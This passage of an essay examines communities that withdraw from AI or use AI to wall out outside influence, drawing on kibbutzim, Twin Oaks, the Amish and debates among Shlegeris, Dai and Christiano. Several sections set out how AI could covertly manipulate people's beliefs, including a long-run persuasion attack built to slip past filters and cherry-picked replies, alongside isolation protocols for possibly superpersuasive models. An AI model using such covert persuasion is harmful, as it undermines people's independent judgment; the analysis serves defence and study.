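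Belief also weakened from one generation to the next. The founders had crossed a continent to live this way, but their children were born into it. Kibbutzim ran their own schools, which taught socialism and cooperation, and for decades children lived together in houses apart from their parents, whom they saw for a few hours a day. The children still lacked the founders' zeal.

Most kibbutzim gave up full equality from the late 1990s, and by 2004 only about 15 percent still practised it. The majority had adopted a "safety net", under which members keep part of what they earn and share the rest. High-school students in the kibbutzim that changed got better grades and dropped out less, presumably because education now led to higher pay. In surveys, members of the less equal kibbutzim rated their neighbours' work ethic higher, while members of those that kept equal sharing rated their community's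 social atmosphere and cultural life higher.

Many kibbutzim have grown again since then, partly because people who grew up in them returned to raise families. Whether a privatised kibbutz is still a commune is debatable, because it kept its land, its name and some mutual aid but gave up the principle that had made it unusual. A sanctuary could similarly survive by letting in the AI it was founded to avoid.

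The kibbutzim kept an economic system very unlike their neighbours' for about eighty years without trying to shut out the outside world or control what members heard. Members did military service at 18, and from the 1980s many had jobs outside the kibbutz. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a community to differ from its surroundings without being sealed off from them. But the kibbutzim also had help from the state and the Zionist movement, which needed them to settle land and absorb immigrants. A community of people avoiding AI would probably be less useful to a government.

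### Twin Oaks and television

Twin Oaks, in rural Virginia, is a closer precedent because it is secular and has deliberately restricted a form of media. Eight people started it in 1967, inspired by *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a community that uses behavioural science to shape its members. They soon lost interest in most of the psychology but kept Skinner's system of labour credits. About a hundred people live there now. Each owes the community a set number of hours of work a week, which can include cooking, childcare, and making hammocks or tofu for sale. The shared income pays for everyone's needs.

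People who want to join Twin Oaks visit for three weeks before the members decide whether to accept them, and then have a trial period. Many stay for only a few years. Leaving costs less than it did on a traditional kibbutz because members can keep the savings they arrived with, although they agree not to live on them while they are members. Like monasteries, Twin Oaks depends mainly on newcomers to replace those who leave.

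Twin Oaks kept television out from its early years. Members did not want its advertising or consumer values, and they thought that people who watched it in the evenings would spend less time with one another. They allowed films on video, which was a sensible distinction because somebody had to choose the film, people often watched it together, and it ended after two hours.

The internet made the distinction much less useful. Twin Oaks needed computers for its businesses, and members wanted them for themselves. The community kept its rule about television but did not ban the internet in the same way, so anyone with a laptop could watch the same programmes alone at any hour. To enforce the rule on laptops, members would have had to check what others were doing in their rooms, and people who had joined a commune for its freedom were unlikely to accept that.

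Amish churches had the same trouble with phones, but a bishop could appeal to a promise made before God. At Twin Oaks the reasons for the rule were practical, and members could weigh them against the convenience of a connection. This makes Sosis and Bressler's result for secular communes look less surprising. A rule that people keep for its benefits will lose support when following it means giving up more, even if the benefits have not changed.

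Twin Oaks has lasted for almost sixty years, even though its limits on television lost most of their force in that time. Shared work and income apparently hold its members together, rather than the rule about screens. A group formed only to avoid AI would have nothing comparable to keep it together if its restrictions weakened. But Twin Oaks is one of the few survivors of the many communes that Americans founded in the late 1960s and early 1970s, so its methods may have been no better than those of the groups that failed.

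### The prospects of a secular community without AI

The modern directories give a rough idea of a secular community's chances. If 78 percent survive each five-year period, the share that lasts twenty years is:

0.78⁴ ≈ 37 percent

If all the untraced communes had closed, 67 percent of religious and secular communes together would have lasted five years, and about 20 percent would have lasted twenty. New communes do worse than established ones, so these lower estimates are probably more accurate for a new group. A group could improve its chances by buying its land outright and recruiting more people before it starts.

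Giving up AI would itself be a sacrifice, and might screen out half-hearted applicants as Iannaccone's theory describes. But a programmer or an accountant might lose most of her income, while a carpenter might hardly notice, so the rule would select people by occupation as well as by commitment. The community could end up short of members with the skills to judge whether AI was still dangerous.

The sacrifice would also change as AI improved. In the earlier example, the committed member stayed when the rule meant giving up 7. If AI became so useful that doing without it meant giving up 13, she would leave too. Something like this happened to the kibbutzim in the 1990s, when Israel's technology boom raised what their most able members could earn in the cities. But if AI took over so much skilled work that wages outside fell, a community with its own land, food and mutual aid would look more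 attractive, though many newcomers would come for the security.

A half-hearted member could also use a chatbot on a hidden phone and still receive mutual aid without making the sacrifices other members make. The community would probably also need a rule that is easier to check, such as a ban on personal phones, which would demand more of committed members. A rich donor could make the problem worse by paying for everything. Iannaccone and Berman argue that outside money attracts free riders unless a group raises its demands to match. They cite Berman's research on Haredi men in Israel, who extended their religious studies by about a decade as support grew more generous over thirty years.

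The next difficulty would be keeping the children. People who left jobs and friends to escape AI would be unusually committed, but their children would not have made that choice, and the most capable would gain the most by leaving. The kibbutzim responded to this problem by withholding education and savings. A sanctuary that did the same would last longer but would weaken the independent thinking it was meant to protect.

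The hardest problem for a secular sanctuary is that its members could find out they were wrong. If ten years passed and their relatives outside seemed to think as clearly as ever, the case for staying would weaken, and members would have no doctrine requiring them to stay anyway. This is a serious disadvantage for a commune meant to last, but it is how things ought to work for people who came to form their own judgments. Bader and colleagues rightly distinguish a commune's survival from its success. A community that closed after fifteen years because its members had examined the evidence and no longer feared AI would count as a failure in data like Sosis's, even though it had given them what they came for.

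## Communities that use AI to keep the outside world out

A commune that gave up AI would struggle to earn a living, keep its children from leaving and stop its members from comparing their lives with other people's. In *Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000* (2025), a short blog post, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagines a community that escapes these problems by using AI heavily. He is not confident that events will go this way, but several steps in his scenario have close parallels among the Amish and Haredim, so we can check them.

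### A scenario in which other things go well

Shlegeris assumes that society gets past four obstacles to a good future. In this scenario, AI systems do not seize power, and they do roughly what people want. No president or company head uses them to rule everyone else. Taxes on AI companies pay for something like a basic income, so people can live without working. Governments keep something like current norms, neither forcing every AI to show its users a range of views nor giving people complete freedom to shut such views out.

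The scenario depends most on its assumption about governments. Shlegeris notes that the United States is much friendlier to homeschooling than many other developed countries. A government that required every child to spend time with outside teachers could stop the scenario early, so the forecast applies mainly to places with American attitudes to parents' rights.

He fears "a Christian homeschool co-op meeting every Wednesday in the year 3000" that teaches that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old. He thinks such groups could matter politically. If societies gave the vote only to people who were alive when AI took off, to prevent anyone from gaining power by having huge numbers of descendants, these believers might remain a voting bloc forever.

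### More danger outside, better walls inside

In the scenario, contact with the outside world becomes more dangerous because AI produces media that holds people's attention far better than today's apps do, and social movements test new messages as fast as AI can write them. Shlegeris also thinks a shortage of talent currently helps hold society together. A small subculture has few good writers and musicians, so its members also watch and read what everyone else does. If AI could supply each subculture with excellent novels and films, its members would have less reason to look elsewhere.

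Manipulation would also get cheaper. Very rich people already attract skilled people who study them in order to get at their money. Suppose that it takes $10,000 of skilled work to study one target, and that the scheme succeeds one time in twenty. It pays only if a success brings in more than:

$10,000 ÷ 0.05 = $200,000

If AI did the same work for $10, the figure would fall to $200, and almost everyone would be worth targeting. (These numbers are invented, but the direction is hard to dispute.)

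Current evidence for this step is mixed. AI beat elite debaters in short conversations, but most of the effect wore off within months, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion did very little. The scenario doesn't depend on the danger being as large as Shlegeris expects, though, because people withdraw when they are afraid. The Gur rabbis banned conversation with AI without waiting for experiments.

AI makes it easier for communities to isolate themselves. Parents who want to shelter their children currently have to review books, find other curricula and look for like-minded families. Shlegeris writes that "with AI, there won't be cracks." He imagines an AI that writes ten thousand engaging novels with values the parents approve of, teaches advanced calculus without mentioning evolution, and alerts parents to worrying patterns in what a child reads.

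The tutor is the most believable part, since parents can already ask a chatbot to teach one subject and leave out another. It is much less certain that nothing would get through. In Bnei Brak, a strict filter that tried to control a chatbot's conversations failed within minutes. A better system might have a second AI check every reply, but most of the leaks in the Amish and Haredi cases came through people or hidden phones. To catch those, an AI would have to listen in cars, kitchens and workshops. Parents might manage this with a young child, but a church would find it harder with adults, who can buy another device or go for a walk.

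It is also unclear whether churches want this much control over belief. Shlegeris mentions "accountability partners", fellow Christians who check on one another, as a current method of maintaining faith. Matthew Milone, who has attended about ten churches and at least a dozen Bible study groups, replied that these partners mostly help people behave as they already think they should. He compared them to two people who agree to confront each other about cheating on a vegan diet. If he is right, using an AI to watch for doubts would be a new practice for many congregations. Some would probably still adopt it. The Satmar Rebbe's order to report AI users suggests that alarmed leaders can extend supervision quickly.

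### Money and long life

Shlegeris argues that the biggest drawback of living in an enclave today is the opportunities people give up. Children from insular communities often lack the qualifications and contacts to get good jobs. If nobody had to work, and AI could deal with outside institutions for them, this would no longer matter.

The cases support him most on this point. Contractors brought mobile phones into Amish communities, and some Haredim loosened their filters because they needed AI for their jobs. A congregation with a guaranteed income could refuse such exceptions.

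But a basic income would also make it easier to leave, which the essay does not discuss. Someone who leaves the Amish at 30 has an eighth-grade education and loses the church's mutual aid. With her own income and an AI tutor, she would have much less to fear. Kibbutz members stayed partly because they could not take their share of the property with them, but people could keep a basic income after leaving. Much would depend on whether governments paid it to each adult or let families and churches control it.

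The last step is biological immortality. Cultures now change partly because old people die and younger ones replace them. Shlegeris argues that this source of change would disappear if the church elders of 2025 were still in charge in 3025. An Amish bishop can already delay a change for years, and an immortal one could delay it indefinitely.

Long life would also give each member more time to leave. About 15 percent of people born Amish leave. If members of an enclave left at that rate over every 60 years of adult life, the share of the original members still there after a thousand years would be:

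0.85^(1000 ÷ 60) ≈ 7 percent

This figure is probably too low, because most people who leave the Amish do so as young adults, and those who stay past 30 may be very unlikely to leave. But nobody has ever kept a belief for longer than a human lifetime, so we can only guess.

Immortality is the most speculative step in the argument and the least necessary, since the Amish have lasted more than three centuries without it. The conclusion depends mainly on two other claims: that AI could block the outside influence that gets into every existing community, and that people would want it to.

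### Would people who reflected choose openness?

Many people Shlegeris knows are more optimistic. They think no one would choose a closed enclave in reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches after weighing all the arguments and bringing their principles and particular judgments into agreement. On this view, homeschooling parents who thought long enough would notice the geological evidence and end up with a more nuanced faith or none.

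Shlegeris answers that most people would not choose to go through this process if they knew where it led. Someone may hold a belief central to who they are and also accept that they should believe whatever they would believe if they were wiser and better informed. If the two conflict, he expects most people to keep the belief. For example, a devout Christian who learned that a superintelligent AI had found no basis for the faith would switch to a competing AI that disagreed. He thinks his friends expect otherwise because they value truth-seeking unusually highly and assume everyone else does too.

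Shlegeris illustrates this with a story about a pastor who asks an AI what more contact with AI will do to his congregation. The AI predicts that members will grow more faithful if they use AI to defend their faith and will lose it if they don't. It then recommends filters, monitoring and lessons that prepare children to resist doubt. This gives the pastor reason to worry that his congregation's future beliefs will depend more on software settings than on whether Christianity is true. Some of the congregation simply follow the advice.

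The evidence from existing communities is more mixed. The secret doubters in Ayala Fader's research looked for arguments against beliefs on which their marriages and friendships depended. Dan and Lena Schrock gave up contact with two daughters to follow a new religious conviction. Such people are a minority, but they show that people sometimes question or change their core beliefs even when this puts their closest relationships at risk.

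Even people who did reflect might not agree. In *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, Allison Duettmann (2023) thinks there may be as many reflective equilibria as individuals. If so, some parents could reflect carefully and still choose a sheltered upbringing for their children.

Shlegeris's main example also makes the issue look easier than it is, because a child who never learns that the Earth is billions of years old has clearly lost something. It is much less clear whether a person owes more to family than to strangers, and a community might reasonably want to protect its answer from a system very good at arguing either side. Milone asked whether Shlegeris thought that making an effort to keep a belief was evidence against it. Such effort can't be strong evidence, since people also have to work to keep true beliefs when most people around them disagree.

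Shlegeris thinks he would find it hard to decide what to expose himself to in such a world, but is confident that he could eventually work it out with his friends' help. The pastor would probably say the same about himself and his congregation. Shlegeris may well have better reasons for his confidence, but a group can't establish that its reasons are better from how confident its members feel.

### Wei Dai's proposal

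Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI and philosophy, welcomed the essay as a rare discussion of a problem he had been raising for years. He suggested what he calls "metaphilosophical paternalism". Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. If researchers could work this out, AI could help people notice errors in their reasoning and resist manipulation, whatever conclusions they were heading towards. He wants to pause AI development until researchers have worked it out, which would presumably take decades.

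One objection in the comments was that many people would judge any such theory by whether it threatened their existing beliefs, so the only way to win them over might be persuasion that works equally well for false conclusions. Another was that there may be no good theory to find. Dai replied that this would be very strange, because it would mean that even with unlimited time there was no agreed way to tell good arguments from bad ones in most of philosophy. He also hoped people might accept a theory before anyone had worked out which of their beliefs it undermined.

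Dai's proposal is attractive because it aims to improve how people think without dictating what they conclude. But he allows that better philosophy might end up justifying centrally imposed rules, or persuasion that works for any conclusion. People whose beliefs were at stake would have good reason to distrust whoever ran the system. Dai pointed to another obstacle in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he called morality in large part a status game and said people are reluctant to admit it. His view fits the Amish and Haredi cases, where rules and devices also show who belongs. Someone who holds a belief partly to show membership may not give it up after hearing a better argument.

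### Would AI companies allow it?

A commenter doubted that any leading company's AI would help keep people ignorant, because the companies' published rules arguably require objectivity. Another commenter replied that OpenAI's rules permit most of what Shlegeris describes, and would let a community's leaders write instructions that its members could not override.

The second commenter seems closer to the truth about OpenAI. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product, then the user's. Developers and users can override most of its guidelines, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the rules that users can change (*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). A developer still may not present an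 AI as neutral while it secretly pushes an agenda, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*.

So a church could probably offer an openly Christian tutor but not one presented as impartial. This openness protects adults who can compare the tutor with something else, but a six-year-old who has only ever had one tutor gains little from the label.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, ranks ethical behaviour, including honesty, above helpfulness to the businesses and people who use the model. Claude might therefore refuse to tell a child as fact that the Earth is six thousand years old. But a tutor can shelter a child without lying, by teaching mathematics and never mentioning geology.

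Neither company's rules bind a community that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers. Mowshowitz quotes a reader, Michael Roe, who thinks open models have already made most of the Model Spec irrelevant. Mowshowitz firmly disagrees, but Roe has a point here, because a community needs only one capable model that follows its instructions.

Whether companies should prevent such uses is a separate question. In the comments, Shlegeris called it illiberal to design every AI around a mandated policy on how people should reflect. He did not think it was obviously a company's place to decide how much of the outside world its users must encounter. A handful of companies that decided what every religious child must hear would have an alarming amount of power, even if they used it well at first.

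One sceptic thought the problem might solve itself, because nobody would sell a chatbot that stopped its users from ever talking to an honest one. Most people would therefore eventually meet an honest chatbot that cared about them, and it would gradually talk them out of any bad situation they were in. The reply was that an AI guard has the same reason to screen this chatbot as to screen one trying to steal from the user, and that parents could reasonably have AI watch any conversation their children had with a stranger's chatbot.

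The blocked helplines on kosher phones show that the sceptic was too hopeful about what companies will sell. A law could require every filter to let adults and older children reach an independent adviser. This would interfere much less with a community's beliefs than a rule about what its tutors must teach. Members would still have to know that the adviser existed and not be afraid to call.

### Dai and Christiano on information bubbles

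In 2021, Dai had discussed AI filters in more detail with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, in the comments on Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In the story, AI runs more and more of the economy until people cannot tell what it is doing and lose control. Dai asked why the people in the story did not go mad first, as nations, factions and individuals bombarded one another with AI propaganda. Christiano answered that their AI systems protected them, so most people never saw hostile content. Dai wondered how this could work unless they retreated into an "info bubble" of trusted people and AIs and cut off everyone else.

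Christiano did not think they would need to go that far. He expected people to ignore most messages from strangers, and pointed out that an attacker usually cannot force anyone to read something. Automated systems would screen each message first and report what effect the sender seemed to intend. Senders would often have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so they would lose something if an attack failed. He compared the problem to computer security and thought it solvable in principle, though perhaps too hard for civilisation in practice. He expected the people easiest to manipulate to lose their influence over the future for a while, and many of them to regain it later.

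Dai then described an attack that is harder to filter. Someone has an AI talk to Christiano in their name, over a long period, until he adopts a certain ideology and spreads it to his friends. Each message looks like ordinary conversation about ethics. Dai suggested that a filter might catch this by predicting what an uncorrupted friend would say and flagging anything unusual, but it could also flag friends who reached unusual conclusions by thinking for themselves. Dai imagined his own AI warning him that telling Christiano he had changed his mind would make Christiano's AI more suspicious of him. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters predicted, and people could not work together on better filters, because any proposed change might be part of an attack.

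Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effects instead of asking whether its sender had been corrupted. If an attacker can predict that a message will mislead him, an equally capable defender can predict it too. He gave a simple model. Let X be the judgment he would reach after ideal deliberation, X′ the judgment he actually reaches, and X″ his AI's best guess at X. An attacker sends a message to distort X′, hoping that X″ will follow. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, then from the attacker's point of view:

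expected X″ after the message = X″ before the message

If the attacker could foresee a rise in X″, the AI could too, and would already have adjusted for it. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Christiano would accept some doctrine after ideal deliberation. A message then convinces him of the doctrine, but the AI had predicted that the message would do so whether or not the doctrine was sound. His new opinion is therefore no evidence for the doctrine, and the AI's estimate stays at 30 percent.

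The reasoning is sound, but it protects only the AI's estimate. Christiano still believes the doctrine, and the AI now has reason to give his opinion less weight. He also listed complications: nobody has defined ideal deliberation, an AI that defers to people does more than treat their opinions as evidence, and an attacker may know things about other people that the defender does not.

He also considered an attacker who thinks of several natural replies and always sends the one that helps its cause most. Suppose that natural replies push a listener in random directions, with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten such replies pushes the listener about 1.5 towards the attacker's view on average. After twenty messages, the total is about 30, while an ordinary conversation would typically drift by 4 or 5. The defender can notice this pattern even though no single message looks suspicious.

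However, good arguments for a true conclusion would also keep pushing in one direction. Christiano acknowledged that a defender who sees only the chosen messages may be unable to tell the two apart, at least where the answer depends on things that other people know. He proposed putting off most moral deliberation until the dangerous period had passed. Dai has since become more pessimistic about the time available. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he argues that without a pause of perhaps several decades, society probably can't reduce all the risks other than AI takeover to an acceptable level.

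### Telling protection from indoctrination

For cruder kinds of manipulation, we can still tell whether a filter protects people or indoctrinates them by testing whether it flags messages for their methods or for their conclusions. Testers could write pairs of messages that use the same false statistic, threat or flattery, one in favour of the community's beliefs and one against. A protective filter would flag both. Testers could also check whether the filter lets through an honest, well-argued case against those beliefs.

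How the filter handles a suspicious message also matters. Christiano's version explains the sender's likely aim and can let the reader decide, while a kosher phone's filter simply blocks the call. Members have a chance to find a filter's mistakes if they can see a list of what it has stopped and ask someone outside about it.

These tests would not catch Dai's patient philosopher, who makes no false statement that anyone can identify. Some filters that most parents consider reasonable would also fail the tests, since parents keep certain ideas from small children however politely someone expresses them. A fairer test of a child's filter would be whether it loosens as the child grows up. Shlegeris's enclave never loosens its filter, even for adults.

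### When the wall is an AI

The members of this enclave would be among the people most exposed to AI influence. An AI would write their novels, teach their children, read their messages and step in whenever someone began to doubt. They would escape many competing persuaders by giving one system almost complete access to their minds. Let's Talk Tech raises a similar concern on a smaller scale about a child whose phone can reach a chatbot and nothing else.

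The elders who are supposed to be in charge could not check the system's work. An elder reading one novel a day would need 27 years to finish all ten thousand. If the novels slightly changed what members admired, or a software update made the tutor slightly more deferential to the company that built it, the elders might not notice until a generation had grown up with it. They might not notice even then, because the same system would be advising them. Shlegeris assumes that the AI broadly does what people ask, which rules out deliberate betrayal but not small errors that nobody catches.

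Amish and Haredi barriers are weaker than AI-enforced ones would be, which leaves members some room to think. A bishop does not know what a member says to her driver, and a rabbi cannot read private notes like Malki's. An AI that watched for "concerning patterns" could detect a member's doubts before they were fully formed. It might respond kindly and with excellent arguments, which would make it harder to resist than a stern rabbi.

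A community could limit AI to tasks such as blocking fraud and labeling suspicious messages, while people did the teaching and made the decisions. This would let more outside influence through, but members could discuss the filter's choices and overrule it. Giving up AI altogether would remove the gatekeeper's influence, but Christiano's argument suggests that a defender needs to be about as capable as the attacker. People without AI would therefore have to rely on outsiders not using it against them.

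## Withdrawing from AI in order to reflect

A group that gave up AI could still be safe if AI systems outside the group protected its interests while its members reflected. Paul Christiano proposed something close to this in 2021, when he argued for "decoupling" deliberation from competition. By deliberation he means working out what we want, which includes moral reflection, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. He fears that as AI speeds up competition, competition will determine what people come to value, because it rewards ideas that spread easily and people who hand decisions to whichever AI is ready first.

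### Christiano's proposal

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about what the future should be like. They could stop competing until they have talked it through, but they would have to halt economic growth as well as fighting, since growth might give one of them an advantage. Christiano thinks this is too much to count on. Instead, each could have an AI that earns money, provides protection and holds whatever it gains until its owner knows what to do with it. Alice's and Bob's own efforts would soon be too small to affect the contest, so they could spend their time thinking.

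The plan works only if the AI reliably does what its owner wants. It also takes time, because the moral change Christiano trusts most comes from many people talking, adjusting their norms a little at a time and raising new generations. He had in mind ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but conceded this might not be realistic. He tentatively guessed that some people would keep deliberating for years or decades, under early agreements that kept them from losing too much by being slow.

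Such agreements have to come early because Alice and Bob both have reason to promise to treat the loser well before they know who is winning, and the winner has much less reason to do so afterwards. Christiano suggests that if they are short of time, they could at least agree to isolate themselves from news of the contest until they have settled the rest. Unlike most sanctuaries, this one would mainly keep out information about power.

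Christiano does not think his plan solves the problem of persuasion. Alice and Bob need to talk, because each knows things the other doesn't, but talking also lets each manipulate the other. They could deliberate separately, possibly for a very long time, but when they met again, each would have to wonder whether the other had become hostile.

### Dai's objection

Wei Dai doubts that people would deliberate well if nothing forced them to. He thinks today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies with those standards conquered others or grew richer. People also use beliefs as signals, so standards of reasoning could change like fashions in clothing once bad reasoning no longer put people at a disadvantage. Some people might never give up a bad idea, or might have their AI make it permanent. Dai guessed that such failures would lose more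 than half of the future's potential value.

Christiano guessed that mistakes the wisest people alive today could avoid account for about 10 percent, and harder ones for another 10 percent. Even so, he considered the problem about as important as AI alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), and thought it received a tenth to a hundredth as much investment. He also granted that competition is a useful check. A community with terrible habits of thought normally loses ground to others, but it would not if an AI kept it rich.

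These numbers are guesses. Dai's evidence was mostly recent cases, such as people close to him becoming certain that the 2020 American election had been stolen, and he agreed that this could not establish permanent decline. The Amish fit part of his argument, since some of their rules seem to last because they show who belongs. But an Amish district whose rules made its members poor would start to lose them, so the Amish get some correction from outside. A sanctuary living on guaranteed income would have to find another way to correct itself, for example by making predictions that could turn out wrong.

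### Defences that keep people apart

A more practical set of proposals, called "anti-superpersuasion", is meant for AI companies whose newest systems might be more persuasive than any human. Only a few employees, known as "model whisperers", would talk to a new system, and they would have no other access to the company's computers. They would use text only, send less than one message every four minutes and take an hour's break after each hour. Each would work with a partner from a very different background, and one of the two would have to approve each of the system's answers before the other saw it. A weaker AI would reword what both the whisperers and the system wrote, partly to stop the system learning enough about the whisperers to manipulate them.

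This arrangement is almost the reverse of a sanctuary, because it isolates the few people exposed to AI. A sanctuary could use similar rules for members who deal with the outside world. Slow text in particular would remove much of the advantage that AI seems to get from volume. But nobody has tested the whole arrangement, and it assumes that someone persuaded by an AI does not become as good as the AI at persuading others. If that is wrong, separating the whisperers from the computers does not protect their colleagues.

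### Ideas that arrive through people

The clearest evidence that people can pass on a machine's idea comes from an experiment in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025). In it, 1,155 people played a game in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Players made ten moves through a network of links that added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses, which people are reluctant to do, to reach links worth 400 points. In half the populations, three of the first eight players were machines that had practised on a thousand networks. Each later player chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, without knowing whether that player was a person or a machine.

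In nine of the fifteen populations that began with machines, people in every later generation used the machines' strategy, although only the first of those generations could have learned it directly from a machine. By the end, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine. In the all-human populations, one of 600 people discovered the strategy.

The strategy spread because players could see one another's scores, and 87 percent chose to learn from the highest scorer. Moral ideas have no score, so they might spread less easily, or they might spread because the person repeating them seems successful, which would be worse.

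Wording appears to spread without any such advantage. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged unscripted. They compared words that ChatGPT favours with a mixture of other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 percent more common than expected 13 to 18 months after the release. In a separate experiment, 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" for "cup". When they later described new pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 3 percent had noticed the pattern.

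Podcast hosts may well use ChatGPT themselves, so this does not establish that its words reach people who never use it. Yakura and colleagues show that the words could reach such people, but they use a simulated network. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate shift in unscripted speech towards words that AI overuses, but presents the cause as less certain, since some of these words may already have been becoming more common. According to the paper, researchers would have to follow speakers for years and record how much AI-written language each encountered to determine the cause.

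AI's influence on opinions matters more to a sanctuary than its influence on vocabulary. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions, some with an assistant that suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. The attitudes of those who had the assistant moved towards its slant. The questions included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A woman who used such an assistant to write to her brother in a sanctuary could pass on its slant as her sincere opinion. The letter might also misrepresent her. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) compared readers' impressions of the same writers from their own words and from AI-assisted text that the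 writers had edited and approved, and found that the assistance distorted those impressions.

So a sanctuary that let in letters and visitors could honestly promise much less AI influence, but not freedom from it. The remaining influence would be easier to discuss, because the brother gets one letter he can show to his friends instead of a thousand private replies. People also sometimes turn against an influence once they recognise it. "Delve" fell to 15 percent below its expected level in science podcasts after it became known as a sign of AI writing, though less noticed words such as "meticulous" stayed common. But influence that arrives more slowly, through letters and visitors, is not always weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that messages from friends or doctors can be unusually effective.

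### Land, income and permission to exist

A sanctuary would also need land and a government that left it alone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served people fairly well largely because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplies these instead, that reason disappears. AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might care as little about its citizens as some oil states do. And people might need AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts.

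In its main text, *Gradual Disempowerment* comes closest to discussing communities that opt out when it considers countries that give up some of AI's economic benefits to preserve human influence. The most powerful economies might then belong to the countries whose people had the least power. David Duvenaud, who worked on the paper, told 80,000 Hours that investors would ask why they should put money into people when fully automated businesses paid better. A sanctuary might therefore find it hard to borrow.

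Being right about how to live would not protect a community that withdrew from AI either. In the Hear This Idea episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi gives the example of early farmers. On one popular view, farming made life worse but fed more people per acre, and farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across most of the world because their larger populations could win fights.

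A community could protect itself to some extent by owning its land outright and never selling or borrowing. In an online discussion of this scenario, one person suggested that such a group could grow slowly however inefficient it was, and another replied that property taxes and other claims would eat away at its land. The size of the tax problem depends on what outsiders would pay. Suppose that 100 people own 1,000 acres worth $5,000 an acre and pay 1 percent a year in property tax:

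1,000 × $5,000 × 0.01 = $50,000, or $500 each

If companies wanted the land for data centres and its price rose tenfold, each member would owe $5,000 a year in tax without any extra income. A tax exemption would solve this, but it would make the group depend on politicians. The Israeli law on kosher phone numbers shows that a legislature will sometimes protect a community's limits on technology, at least when the community has votes to offer.

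The Amish have grown for a century inside one of the world's most competitive economies, so competition does not quickly force everyone to automate. But they support themselves by selling furniture, milk and building work to their neighbours, and their record would be a poor guide if AI and robots provided these for almost nothing. Christiano's plan avoids this problem by having AI earn the group's living, but the members' freedom to reflect then depends on a system they no longer monitor.

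### Who would volunteer

The people most willing to leave AI behind would probably already distrust it, and they would tend to have jobs they could leave and no small children or sick parents to look after. If such a group concluded that AI had damaged people's values, outsiders could reasonably reply that its members had believed this when they arrived. Choosing people who are hard to persuade would make the group even less representative. The anti-superpersuasion proposals screen whisperers for low neuroticism and, optionally, an unusual background, which makes sense for a dangerous job but not for a group meant to think on everyone's behalf.

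A lottery would help make the people in a sanctuary representative of the public. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which discussed abortion over five weekends in 2016 and 2017, had 99 members whom a polling company chose to reflect the electorate. A sanctuary could invite people at random, pay their wages, guarantee their jobs and arrange care for their families. Many would still refuse to spend months away from home, so the organisers should ask them the same questions as the participants and publish how the two groups' answers differ.

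Even a representative group would bring AI's influence with it. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy. Their slight initial bias faded with practice. They then saw the answers of an AI with the same kind of bias, and changed their own answers about a third of the time when it disagreed with them. Using the AI made their judgments more biased. Judging faces is very different from making ethical judgments, but someone who has asked a chatbot for advice for ten years may have picked up habits of judgment that she can't identify and that won't disappear just because she stops using it.

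### What a small group would miss

Twenty thoughtful people may all lack the same fact or objection. If 2 percent of the population hold some unusual but important view, the chance that a randomly chosen group of 20 includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent

With 150 people, it is about 95 percent. A lone dissenter may also keep quiet, particularly if she has to eat with everyone she disagrees with.

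A like-minded group that gives up AI might lose a source of disagreement that it needs more than other groups do. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. An AI told to be neutral changed opinions more in groups of similar participants than in mixed ones, arguably because similar participants otherwise just reinforce one another. AI models played the participants, so this is only a hypothesis about human groups.

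People can supply disagreement too. A sanctuary could pay critics to visit and listen to what they say, much as Benedict's Rule told abbots to listen to a visiting monk's reasonable complaints. Better still, several groups could work on the same question without seeing one another's conclusions. If they agreed, the agreement would be less likely to come from shared manners or one forceful member, though they could all have inherited the same mistake from the society they grew up in.

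Missing knowledge is harder to replace, especially knowledge about AI. People who left two years ago would now be arguing about systems that hardly anyone still uses. They might also miss good ideas, as nearly all the human-only populations did in the network game. Some moral questions, such as what we owe to strangers, change little from year to year, but others, such as whether an AI can suffer or who should control it, depend on facts that the group would struggle to get without AI's help.

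A partial solution is to admit only AI output that people can check without trusting the system. The anti-superpersuasion proposals include limiting a system to mathematical proofs, code and scientific text. A computer can verify a formal proof whoever wrote it, so members could safely use the result. But somebody still chooses which proofs and papers to request, and few moral arguments come in a form that a computer can verify. I think it would help more to pair the group with a second one that used AI freely on the same questions. Where they disagreed, both could check whether one had missed a fact or the other had been tricked.

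### Taking the conclusions back

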